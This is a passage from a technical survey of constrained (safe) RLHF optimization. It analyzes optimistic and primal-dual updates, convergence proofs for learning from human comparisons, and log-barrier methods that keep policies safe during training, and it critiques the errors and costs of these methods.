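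### Oscillation in a two-variable game

The standard example is the game $\min_x\max_y xy$, whose solution is $x=y=0$. Think of $x$ as the amount by which $\lambda$ is too high and $y$ as the constraint margin. A high price widens the margin, a wide margin lowers the price, and a low price then shrinks the margin. Simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$ are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

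Each step is at a right angle to the line from the current point to the solution. By the Pythagorean theorem, it multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the path spirals outward. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that this happens at every positive step size.

Optimistic steps replace the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, which amounts to guessing that the gradient will change again as it just did:

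$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

The table gives distances from the solution as multiples of the starting distance.

| Steps | Step size | Plain steps, last point | Plain steps, average of all points | Optimistic steps, last point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 145 | 1.44 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.65 | 0.009 | 0.61 |

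With plain steps, the average approaches the solution only if longer runs use smaller steps. Even then, the last point is farther from the solution than the starting point was. In the third row, the average is very close to the solution, but the last point is no closer than in the first row.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that the last point of an optimistic method converges in games of this kind, where the objective is linear in each player's variables. De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, showed that the convergence is exponential and found which step sizes achieve it. For $xy$, any step size below $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ works. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2021) proved that plain steps also converge in such games when combined with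 Lookahead, which regularly pulls the current point back toward an earlier one.

### What the KL penalty changes

Safe RLHF differs from this game because the KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy, which damps the rotation. The penalty is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so $xy-\frac{\beta}{2}y^2$ is a better model of RLHF. For small steps, each plain step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about $\sqrt{1-\eta\beta+\eta^2}$, so the path spirals inward when $\eta<\beta$ and outward when $\eta>\beta$.

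The same calculation works for the constrained problem over all distributions. If the policy takes small natural-gradient steps (gradient steps that measure distance by KL divergence) and $\lambda$ changes at the same time, plain updates converge near the solution when

$$\eta<\frac{\beta}{V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of cost among the best policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. For $\beta=0.1$ and a standard deviation of five points, $\eta$ must be below 0.004.

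Li and colleagues use the game without a penalty to argue that plain methods may fail in constrained RLHF. Their example with a penalty has one prompt and two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0 and costs of 0.7 and −0.3. The reference policy gives the costly response 30% of the time, the most that a cost limit of zero allows, so it is also the best policy. With $\beta=0.05$ and a step size of 0.6 for $\lambda$, plain updates oscillated and optimistic ones converged. Here $V=0.3\times0.7=0.21$, so plain updates would also have converged near the solution with a step size below about 0.24.

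The order of the updates also matters. If each update to $\lambda$ uses the cost of the newly updated policy, plain updates converge near the solution even at a step size of 0.6. A delay in measuring cost can undo this benefit, and Safe RLHF introduces such a delay by using a moving average of recent costs. Optimism is therefore most useful when $\beta$ is small, $\lambda$ changes quickly or the cost estimate lags behind the policy.

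### One framework for earlier algorithms

Li and colleagues describe the earlier methods as versions of a single algorithm with two replaceable parts. One part improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, and the other estimates the violation and adjusts $\lambda$. The methods differ mainly in how far they improve the policy before $\lambda$ changes:

- Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps, so the policy and $\lambda$ can chase each other.
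- Zhang and colleagues train the policy close to its optimum for each $\lambda$. They chose this approach partly because iterative primal-dual methods "often fail to converge".
- Huang and colleagues use the formula for the best policy, so only $\lambda$ moves until they have found its final value.

When the policy is always the best response to $\lambda$, updating $\lambda$ is descent on the convex dual function, and small enough steps do not cause a spiral. But finding the best response requires either a long training run for every $\lambda$ or a formula that a real network may not match. Optimistic updates are meant to converge using only gradient steps that take little compute.

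The proposed algorithm keeps a current policy $\hat\pi_t$ and multiplier $\hat\lambda_t$, along with predictions $\pi_t$ and $\lambda_t$. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the policy: choose $\pi_t$ to maximize $L(\pi,\lambda_{t-1})-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)$, averaged over prompts.
2. Predict the multiplier: $\lambda_t=\max\{0,\hat\lambda_t+\eta(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t-1}}[c]-\tau)\}$.
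3. Update the policy: choose $\hat\pi_{t+1}$ as in step 1, but with $\lambda_t$ in place of $\lambda_{t-1}$.
4. Update the multiplier: $\hat\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\hat\lambda_t+\eta(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[c]-\tau)\}$.

The weight $\omega$ limits how far the policy can move in one round. Both parts thus respond to a forecast of the other.

### The theorem over all distributions

The theorem assumes strict feasibility, scores no larger than $M$ in size, and a reference policy that gives every response a probability of at least some $p>0$. With $m$ constraints, it sets $\omega=3\sqrt m\,M$ and $\eta=1/(2\omega)$. Li and colleagues then claim that

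$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^\star-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\le A\,\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad \rho=\max\Big\{\frac{\omega}{\omega+\beta},\,\frac{50}{63}\Big\},$$

where $A$ depends on the starting point. With one constraint, $M=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound would halve about every 416 rounds. It would also limit the last policy's violation, because a policy at KL divergence $\kappa$ from $\pi^\star$ exceeds the cost limit by at most $M\sqrt{2\kappa}$.

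However, the proof contains an error. It uses an inequality about the length of a sum of three vectors, and this inequality is false for the constants chosen. For the numbers 1, 0 and −1, which sum to zero, the inequality would require $0\ge0.36$.

The error also affects the result, as a small change to the two-response example shows. If both costs are divided by 100, the constraint still allows the costly response at most 30% of the time, but the optimal $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 100. With $M=1$, each round raises $\lambda$ by at most $0.007/6$, so if $\lambda$ starts at zero, it cannot exceed 1.2 after 1,000 rounds. According to the theorem, it should be within 0.03 of 100 by then. During these rounds, $\lambda$ is far too low to restrain the policy, which gives the costly response almost every time.

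The claimed rate therefore cannot hold for every problem that meets the assumptions. A correct rate must depend on how much cost varies between responses, since $\lambda$ gets little feedback when all responses have about the same cost. Optimistic updates may still converge in this example, but much more slowly.

### Other last-iterate theorems

In earlier work on constrained Markov decision processes, Ding, Wei and colleagues proved that the last policy of an optimistic method converges at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per step (*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, 2023). Lu and colleagues caution that this rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

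Ding and colleagues also analyzed a method that damps the updates to both the policy and $\lambda$, by rewarding randomness in the policy and pulling $\lambda$ slightly toward zero at each step. The damping shifts the solution a little, so greater accuracy requires weaker damping and more steps. According to Lu and colleagues, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ with this method takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, while their own damped method takes $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 3,200 times as many updates with Lu and colleagues' method, compared with a million times as many with the earlier one.

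Lu and colleagues also drop the assumption that every state can be a starting state. This assumption is harmless for single responses, because each prompt is a starting state. But in a conversation, it would require every possible exchange to occur as an opening. Their results cover tables of probabilities and log-linear policies, which compute probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, but not deep networks. For log-linear policies, the approximation error must be at most of order $\epsilon^4$.

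### Networks and the size of the neighborhood

For policies with shared parameters, Li and colleagues replace the exact maximization with natural-gradient steps. They claim that the last iterate then reaches only a neighborhood of the best policy the network can represent. The bound gains an extra term that approaches $\frac{2}{1-\rho}$ times

$$\Big(G+(\omega+\beta)\log\frac1p\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2C\epsilon}{p}}+(\omega+\beta)\Big(1+\frac1p\Big)\frac{C\epsilon}{p}.$$

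Here $\epsilon$ is the error in the parameters after each update, $C$ measures how strongly the parameters affect log-probabilities, $G$ bounds the combined score, and $p$ is now the smallest probability that any allowed policy gives to any response.

This term vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, but the second part of the expression contains $1/p^2$, which is enormous for a language model. There are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token responses, so $p$ is at most $10^{-45}$, and the bound is informative only if $C\epsilon$ is below about $10^{-90}$. Developers also cannot calculate the neighborhood's size for a real model, because $\epsilon$ is the distance to an ideal update that nobody can compute, and $C$ must hold for every pair of parameter settings.

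The proof also treats the set of policies the network can represent as convex, but the stated assumption is only that the set of parameters is convex. A mixture of two networks' output distributions is generally not the output of any single network of the same size. The result for networks also relies on the faulty inequality.

### Experiments with aggressive step sizes

Li and colleagues tested optimism on the reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using the first-round Beaver reward and cost models and about 27,000 training prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The only constraint was an average cost of at most zero, and the only baseline was the plain primal-dual method. Both methods trained the policy with PPO. The optimistic version applied the correction $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ only to the update of $\ln\lambda$. The algorithm in the theorem also makes predictions for the policy, so the experiment did not test that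 algorithm.

The researchers chose large step sizes to make the plain method unstable. The step size for $\lambda$ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 in the first round of Safe RLHF. They report that the optimistic version met the constraint, while the plain version became less safe by the end of training. The optimistic model's responses also had a higher average reward and a better average safety score in evaluation.

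These scores are for the final model rather than for an average over iterates. But the paper presents them only in graphs and doesn't state by how much each final model met or missed the limit. It scored the results with the same cost model it used in training and included no human evaluation. It also reports no comparison at ordinary step sizes, so the experiment doesn't show whether optimistic updates help when the plain method is already stable.

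## Policy gradients from human comparisons: convergence without a reward model

Most of the theorems so far take the reward and cost scores as given, but in practice these scores come from learned models that make mistakes. Liu and colleagues propose two primal-dual algorithms that don't use such models. At every training step, the algorithms collect new human judgments and use them to update the policy directly. Liu and colleagues claim that both algorithms converge to the best feasible policy at a known rate, which Dai and colleagues did not show for Safe RLHF.

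DPO also avoids a separate reward model. However, Zhang and Ying point out in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) that its formula for the best policy holds only for single responses, or when each action fully determines the next state. The second condition fails in a conversation because the user's next message is unpredictable.

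### Three one-bit judgments

Liu and colleagues' CMDP has no fixed end. Its state is the conversation so far, and its action is what the model generates next. Each step has a helpfulness score $r$ and a safety score $g$, both between 0 and 1. The helpfulness return of a conversation $\tau$ is the discounted total $R_r(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, and $R_g(\tau)$ is the same sum for safety. With $\gamma=0.9$, returns lie between 0 and 10. The aim is to maximize the expected helpfulness return $V_r$ while keeping the expected safety return $V_g$ at or above a floor $b$. The objective has no KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original one.

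Nobody observes $r$ or $g$. Human evaluators read finished conversations and answer three yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is $\tau_1$ more helpful than $\tau_0$? | $\sigma_r\big(R_r(\tau_1)-R_r(\tau_0)\big)$ |
| Is $\tau_1$ more harmless than $\tau_0$? | $\sigma_g\big(R_g(\tau_1)-R_g(\tau_0)\big)$ |
| Is $\tau_0$ harmless? | $\sigma_c\big(R_g(\tau_0)-b\big)$ |

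The third question does the same job as the safety labels in Safe RLHF, with the boundary at a safety return of exactly $b$.

The link functions $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_c$ must be known to run the algorithms. If $M$ people answer a question and a share $\hat p$ of them say yes, then $\sigma^{-1}(\hat p)$ estimates the difference in return. For the logistic link, $\sigma^{-1}(\hat p)=\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$, so a 75% majority gives an estimate of about 1.1.

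As in PD-DPO, a unanimous vote would give an infinite estimate, so the algorithms clip the estimate at the largest possible return. This causes large errors when there are few evaluators. Suppose the true difference in return between two conversations is 3 and the largest possible return is 10. Each evaluator prefers the better conversation with probability 0.95, so a panel of 16 is unanimous 46% of the time, and the estimate is then 10. The average estimate over many panels is about 5.9, nearly twice the true difference.

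Inversion also gives wrong margins if people do not follow the assumed link. Suppose the floor is $b=8$. Nine conversations in ten exceed it by 0.8, and the tenth falls short by 8, so the average margin is −0.08 and the policy violates the constraint. If one judgment in ten is a coin flip, 5% of evaluators will call even the worst conversation harmless. Inverting a logistic link then gives that conversation a margin of −2.9 instead of −8, and the estimated average margin becomes +0.35. Adding evaluators does not correct this error, which masks the rare, severe failures that a safety constraint should catch.

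### NPGPD-HF: comparing first moves

The first algorithm is the natural policy gradient primal-dual method from human feedback (NPGPD-HF). It estimates the advantage of each action, which is the expected return from taking that action first and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the policy throughout. Each training step has four parts:

1. From every state $s$, generate $N$ conversations with the current policy. For every state and action $a$, generate $N$ more that begin with $a$.
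2. Ask $M$ evaluators to compare each conversation that begins with $a$ with one that starts freely from the same state, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Invert the link functions and average over the $N$ pairs to get the estimated advantages $\hat A_r(s,a)$ and $\hat A_g(s,a)$.
3. Generate $N$ conversations from ordinary starting states and ask $M$ evaluators whether each is harmless. Invert and average to get an estimate $\hat h$ of the constraint margin $V_g-b$.
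4. Update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\big(\hat A_r(s,a)+\lambda_t\hat A_g(s,a)\big)\Big),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\eta_2\hat h.$$

The algorithm keeps the multiplier $\lambda$ between 0 and $\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\xi}$, where $\xi$ is the margin by which some known policy satisfies the constraint. This upper limit is at least twice the optimal multiplier. The policy update resembles the formula for the optimal policy from which DPO is derived, with the current policy in place of the reference policy.

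Ding and three colleagues introduced this method in 2020, without the human judgments, for problems in which the learner observes rewards. The extended version, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), also covers policies with shared parameters, up to an approximation error. The theorems of Liu and colleagues cover only tabular policies.

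Sampling from every state is easy in a small simulation. With a language model, a developer can restart a conversation from any saved text, but a person or a program has to supply the user's later messages. A bigger obstacle is that every possible text is a separate state, and there are far too many to sample from each one.

### ZPGPD-HF: random changes to the policy

The second algorithm, the zeroth-order policy gradient primal-dual method from human feedback (ZPGPD-HF), avoids visiting every state. "Zeroth-order" means it estimates a gradient from function values alone, without derivatives. The idea comes from Zhang and Ying, who used it for RLHF without constraints.

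At each step, the algorithm draws a random unit vector $v$ and changes the $d$ policy parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta+\mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small number. The original and changed policies each produce $N$ conversations, in pairs with the same starting state. $M$ evaluators compare each pair for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether the original policy's conversation is harmless. For helpfulness, the estimated gradient is

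$$\frac{d}{\mu}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\sigma_r^{-1}(\hat p_{r,n})\,v,$$

and the safety gradient has the same form. If people prefer the changed policy's conversations, the parameters move toward $v$, and otherwise they move away from it. The multiplier changes as in NPGPD-HF.

The factor $d$ is needed because one comparison measures the slope in only one of $d$ directions. The estimates are right on average over random directions, but each one can be far off. In 40 dimensions, a random line is typically about 81° from the true gradient. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that all $N$ pairs share the same $v$, so collecting more pairs does not bring a step's estimate closer to the true gradient. They instead draw a new direction for each pair.

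The theorem for ZPGPD-HF also assumes that $\theta$ is a table of probabilities. When the algorithm adds a random vector to $\theta$, the entries for a state generally no longer sum to one, and some may be negative. The changed table is then not a policy, and the published algorithm has no step that turns it back into one before generating conversations.

### The convergence theorems

Theorem 3.1 covers NPGPD-HF. Over $T$ training steps with conversations of length $H$, the average shortfall in reward and the constraint violation are each at most a constant times

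$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the error from stopping after $T$ steps. The second comes from estimating a probability from only $M$ answers, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the inverse link function. The third comes from cutting off a conversation that could continue forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, this third term is about 1.2 if the conversation is cut off after 20 steps and 0.002 if it is cut off after 80.

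To bound the violation, the proof first shows that the reward shortfall plus $C$ times the violation is at most some $\delta$, where $C$ is the cap on $\lambda$. An unsafe policy can earn more reward than the best safe one, but by at most $\lambda^\star$ times its violation. Since $C\ge2\lambda^\star$, this extra reward can cancel at most half of the $C$ term, so the violation is at most $2\delta/C$.

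Theorem 4.1 gives weaker bounds for ZPGPD-HF:

| Source of error | NPGPD-HF | ZPGPD-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | $1/\sqrt T$ | $d/T^{1/4}$ |
| Evaluators, effect on violation | $L\sqrt{\log M/M}$ | $d^{3/2}(\log M/M)^{1/4}$ |
| Evaluators, effect on reward | $L\sqrt{\log M/M}$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log M/M}$ as printed |
| Length of conversations | $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)}$ |

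The square root in the third row does not follow from the proof. If the error in an estimated return difference is $e$, dividing by $\mu$ magnifies it to $e/\mu$. A larger $\mu$ reduces this error but makes the slope estimate less local, which adds an error proportional to $\mu$. The total error is smallest when $\mu\approx\sqrt e$, and it is then also proportional to $\sqrt e$. Since $e$ is already of order $\sqrt{\log M/M}$, the result is a fourth root for reward as well as for violation. The appendix uses this value of $\mu$, but its last line has the wrong exponent. Ignoring all other factors, an error of 0.01 requires about 117,000 evaluators with the square root and 2.1 billion with the fourth root.

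The theorem and its proof also differ on the starting policy. The theorem assumes that its reward is at most that of the best safe policy, but the proof requires it to be at least that high. A model trained only for helpfulness might meet the proof's condition, but a developer cannot check this without knowing the best safe policy's reward.

The bound in the ZPGPD-HF theorem also depends on the ratio between how often the best policy visits each state and how often conversations start there. If the best policy reaches a state where no conversation starts, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no information. Most states in the middle of a conversation are like this.

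### The missing number of conversations

Neither bound contains $N$, the number of conversations or pairs per estimate. This is suspicious, because two conversations from the same policy can differ in quality by chance. Adding evaluators makes the measurement of that difference more accurate but does not remove the difference.

For ZPGPD-HF, the omission makes the theorem false as stated. Suppose there is a single prompt with two safe responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0, and each conversation ends after one reply. The policy starts by giving each response half the time, and $N=1$. As $M$ grows, the theorem's rule makes $\mu$ shrink. The first pair with different rewards then produces a very large step in an essentially random direction, and the policy always gives the same response afterward. Half the time, this is the worse response. The policy can then switch to the better response only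 if the changed version happens to give it, which has probability at most about $\mu$ per step. With enough evaluators, the expected shortfall therefore stays near one half however many steps training takes, while the theorem's bound goes to zero.

The error enters where the proof drops the product of the noise in the gradient and the resulting change in the policy. The noise causes part of that change, so the product does not average out to zero. Zhang and Ying avoid the problem. Their bound on the squared length of the gradient is of order

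$$\frac{Hd}{T}+\frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M}+\frac{Hd^{3/2}}{\sqrt N},$$

and they use larger perturbations when $N$ is small. On the other hand, they guarantee only a stationary policy, one that no small change in the parameters improves to first order, which may be far from the best.

The proof for NPGPD-HF has a similar gap. It bounds the average error of the estimated advantages, then weights these errors by the updated policy. But that policy favors actions whose advantages the algorithm has just overestimated. A valid proof would have to account for this and might need a term that shrinks as $N$ grows. The example above does not refute this theorem.

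### Safe iterates can offset unsafe ones

Even where the proofs work, they bound the violation of an average,

$$\Big[\,b-\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}V_g^{(t)}\Big]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. As with the other guarantees for averages, slack at some steps can cancel violations at others. If the floor is 5 and the iterates alternate between safety returns of 3 and 7, this quantity is zero. The proofs also average over repeated training runs before taking the positive part, so a safe run can offset an unsafe one.

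The last lines of both proofs put the positive part inside the sum, which would be a much stronger result than the preceding steps support. With the positive part inside the sum, the alternating example would have an average violation of 1.

When a policy is a table of action probabilities for each state, there is a single policy with exactly the iterates' average reward and safety. Its probability of taking an action in a state is the iterates' total discounted frequency of taking that action there, divided by their total discounted frequency of visiting the state. Using this policy is better than picking a random iterate for each conversation, because every conversation comes from a policy that meets the average bound. But the algorithms do not compute it, and constructing it for a language model would require visit frequencies for an astronomical number of conversations.

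### The cost in human judgments

Liu and colleagues recommend increasing $M$ in proportion to $T\log T$, so that the evaluators' term shrinks as fast as the first one. For $T=10{,}000$, the first term is 0.01 and $M$, ignoring constants, is about 92,000 evaluators per comparison.

A tiny problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs, and NPGPD-HF requires answers to two questions about each. Including the harmlessness judgments, it needs about 7.5 million answers per training step even with $N=1$, or 75 billion in all. For comparison, the BeaverTails dataset contains about 360,000 comparisons on each criterion, and a reward model can reuse them throughout training.

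The constants make the evaluators' term larger. For the logistic link, the slope $L$ is at least 4, which raises the term from 0.01 to about 0.045. If returns can differ by 10, the steepest slope is $2+e^{10}+e^{-10}\approx22{,}000$. Getting the term below 1 would then take about 11 billion evaluators per comparison, more than the world's population. This worst case arises only for pairs in which one conversation is overwhelmingly better, but the theorem's bound must cover such pairs.

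Chen and colleagues reduce the dependence on $M$ by extending the inverse link beyond its normal range with straight lines instead of clipping. The systematic error then shrinks as $1/M$ instead of $1/\sqrt M$, and the remaining error averages out over conversations. This helps little with small panels. In the earlier example of 16 evaluators, a unanimous vote would count as 11 instead of 10. With returns that differ by up to 10, their bound on the systematic error falls below 1 only at about 61 million evaluators.

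### A simulation with 10 states

The only experiment by Liu and colleagues used a random CMDP with 10 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.9$. Conversations were 80 steps long, and a computer simulated the evaluators with logistic links, using 16, 64 or 256 evaluators per question.

With NPGPD-HF, the reward gap fell quickly and then leveled off. Increasing the number of evaluators $M$ from 16 to 64 helped, but 256 did about as well as 64. The constraint violation fell at nearly the same rate for all three values. ZPGPD-HF was much slower, and with 16 evaluators its final reward was markedly worse. These results suggest that the algorithms need far fewer evaluators than the worst-case bounds imply, at least when the assumed link function is exactly right.

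Two details make the curves hard to interpret. The safety floor was $b=0.55$, but with scores between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, even a policy that acts at random would have a safety return of around 5. Liu and colleagues say they rescaled the scores, but don't say how. If they shrank returns to at most 1, inverting the link became far easier, because $L$ is then only about 5.

They also report computing the best reward by value iteration, a standard method that ignores constraints. If they applied it to reward alone and the constraint was binding, their benchmark was too high, and even the best safe policy would show a reward gap. The linear program in their appendix would give the correct benchmark.

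The experiment included no language model and no human judges, though Chen and colleagues have since tested a primal-dual baseline on a language model.

### Regret and sample complexity

Another measure of a learning algorithm is its regret, the total reward it gives up during learning compared with the best policy. If Theorem 3.1 holds, the total shortfall of NPGPD-HF over $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt T$ when $M$ grows as recommended. But this total counts one policy per step and ignores the many extra conversations that the algorithm generates from chosen states and actions.

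There appears to be no published regret bound specifically for constrained RLHF, although research on dueling bandits, which learn from comparisons between options, may contain closer results. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* traces regret analysis for comparisons of whole trajectories to Novoseller et al. (2020), whose work had no safety constraint.

More is known about how many human judgments are enough to reach an error of $\epsilon$. The figures below ignore logarithmic factors. Those for the first two methods are optimistic because they follow from the bounds above with the corrected exponent and $N=1$.

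| Method | Judgments needed | What stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| NPGPD-HF | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^{4}$ | The average over iterates |
| ZPGPD-HF | $d^{10}/\epsilon^{8}$ | The average over iterates |
| Chen and colleagues | $1/\epsilon^{8}+d^5/\epsilon^{7}$ | Every policy used in training, with high probability |

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the error takes 16 times as many judgments with NPGPD-HF and 256 times as many with ZPGPD-HF. Halving the error in the scores takes only four times as many comparisons with a fixed dataset and linear scores, as in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. That approach reuses every comparison but needs a dataset with good coverage.

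Regret bounds exist for constrained reinforcement learning in which the learner observes rewards and costs. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes between limiting the total violation over all episodes and the stricter goal of satisfying the constraint in every episode. At least one earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, achieves the stricter goal with regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, if the learner starts with a known safe policy. The same paper notes that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{|S||A|K}$ over $K$ episodes of length $H$. This limit comes from unconstrained learning, and it also applies to constrained learning because the constraint may be one that every policy satisfies. By the same reasoning, constrained RLHF is at least as hard in the worst case as unconstrained RLHF.

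## Log-barrier updates: keeping every policy safe during training

The algorithms of Liu and colleagues bound only the average violation over a training run, so many of the policies they run may be unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* raises the same objection to Safe RLHF. Chen and colleagues set a stricter requirement called safe exploration, under which every policy that an algorithm runs to collect data must meet all the constraints. This includes the iterates and the slightly changed policies that zeroth-order methods use to estimate a gradient, because people read and compare the responses of those changed policies.

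Violating a safety constraint during training often harms nobody. In Safe RLHF, for example, learned models score the responses, and developers can discard the intermediate policies. Meeting the constraints throughout training matters more when a company updates a deployed assistant from its users' reactions, when a model in training can send messages or run code, or when developers might stop a run early and keep the current policy. The constraints limit only averages, however, so a policy that meets them may still produce some harmful responses.

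Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, proved a similar guarantee for learners that observe rewards and costs directly. Their algorithm estimates gradients from the current policy's own behavior, so it runs no policies other than the iterates. It needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. In their comparison, the most sample-efficient algorithm that limits only the average violation needs $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and one that makes only the last iterate safe needs $\varepsilon^{-14}$. These algorithms cover different classes of policy, and some need a simulator, so the exponents are only roughly comparable.

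### A price that rises before a violation

Chen and colleagues' algorithm is called ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient). Its central idea comes from *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022), a study of learners that get only noisy information about how close they are to violating a constraint.

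Suppose there are $m$ constraints, and let $\alpha_i=V_{g_i}-b_i$ be the policy's margin on constraint $i$. Instead of the Lagrangian, the algorithm maximizes

$$B_\eta=V_r+\eta\sum_{i=1}^m\log\alpha_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, so the limit acts as a wall. The gradient is

$$\nabla B_\eta=\nabla V_r+\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\eta}{\alpha_i}\nabla V_{g_i}.$$

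The weight $\eta/\alpha_i$ plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ in a primal-dual method, but it rises as the policy nears the constraint limit, whereas $\lambda$ rises only after the policy has violated the constraint. With $\eta=0.05$, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.05, and 10 at a margin of 0.005. Training settles where the weight equals the optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$, at a margin of about $\eta/\lambda^\star$. The final policy therefore stays slightly inside the limit and loses some reward.

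A log barrier does not keep a policy safe if an update is large enough to cross the safety limit. Suppose a policy has one parameter $x$, its reward is $x$ and its margin is $1-x$. With $\eta=0.05$, the barrier objective peaks at $x=0.95$. At $x=0.8$ the slope is 0.75, so a gradient step with step size 0.5 would move the policy to 1.175, past the safety limit of 1. If each step is limited to half the current margin, the policy moves to 0.9 and then to 0.95, where the slope is zero.

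### Safe steps from noisy judgments

In RLHF the algorithm must estimate both the margins and the gradients from yes-or-no judgments. It does this by inverting a known link function, as in ZPGPD-HF, the zeroth-order method of Liu and colleagues. Errors in the margins matter more because the margins are in the denominator. An error in a gradient is multiplied by $\eta/\alpha_i$, while the effect of an error in a margin is proportional to $\eta/\alpha_i^2$. When $\eta$ and $\alpha_i$ are both 0.05, these factors are 1 and 20.

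ZO-LBPG therefore replaces each estimated margin with a lower confidence bound, $\underline\alpha_i$, which is the estimate minus an allowance for error, $w_c$. If the estimate is 0.20 and the allowance is 0.08, the algorithm uses a margin of 0.12, which raises the weight on safety from 0.25 to 0.42.

ZO-LBPG estimates gradients by comparing responses from the current policy and a changed one. If the two sampled independently, chance would account for most of the difference, so the algorithm gives both the same random seed. At each position, the sampler lists the possible tokens in a fixed order, gives each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random number. If there are only two tokens, and one policy gives the first a probability of 60% while the other gives it 61%, the policies choose differently 1% of the time with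 a shared random number, compared with 48% with independent numbers.

Coupling works for single responses, where the model's sampling is the only source of randomness. In a conversation, the seed would also have to determine the user's replies, which is possible only if a program simulates the user.

The step size then limits how much margin an update can use:

$$\psi=\min\left\{\frac{1}{\hat M},\;\min_i\frac{\underline\alpha_i}{\sqrt{M_V\,\underline\alpha_i}+2\bar\beta_i}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\hat g\|}\right\}.$$

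Here $\hat g$ is the estimated gradient of the barrier objective, and $\hat M$ bounds the curvature of that objective along the step. $M_V$ bounds the curvature of the safety returns, and $\bar\beta_i$ is an upper confidence bound on how fast margin $i$ changes in the direction of the step. The first term in the minimum makes steps small enough to improve the objective. The second prevents each margin $i$ from shrinking by more than $\underline\alpha_i/2$. If $\underline\alpha_i=0.2$, $\bar\beta_i=0.5$ and $M_V=0.5$, the parameters can move at most 0.15, which shrinks the margin by at most 0.08.

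### The safety theorem

Halving a margin never makes it negative, but repeated halving could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Theorem 4.2 rules this out. With probability at least $1-T\delta$ over $T$ training steps, every iterate has margins of at least $c\eta$, and every changed policy has margins of at least $c\eta/2$. Here $\delta$ is the chance that the estimates at a given step are worse than their confidence bounds allow, and

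$$c=\frac32\left(\frac{\ell}{18\,m\,L_V}\right)^m.$$

$L_V$ is the fastest rate at which a safety return can change with the parameters. The proof shows that near the limit, the product of the smallest margins cannot fall. This product is just the margin when there is one constraint, but with several, one margin can shrink while others grow, so the guaranteed minimum for each is much lower.

Since $\ell$ is at most $L_V$, the constant $c$ is at most 0.083 for one constraint, 0.0012 for two and 0.0000095 for three. With a separate constraint for each of the 14 harm categories in the BeaverTails data, $c$ is at most $4\times10^{-34}$, so the margin is positive but practically zero.

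Apart from enough data, small enough perturbations and smooth policies, the theorem needs three main assumptions:

- Developers know a starting policy that meets every constraint with some margin. Chen and colleagues suggest a supervised fine-tuned model, but such a model can be far from safe, as Alpaca-7B was. ZO-LBPG cannot repair an unsafe model, because the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined.
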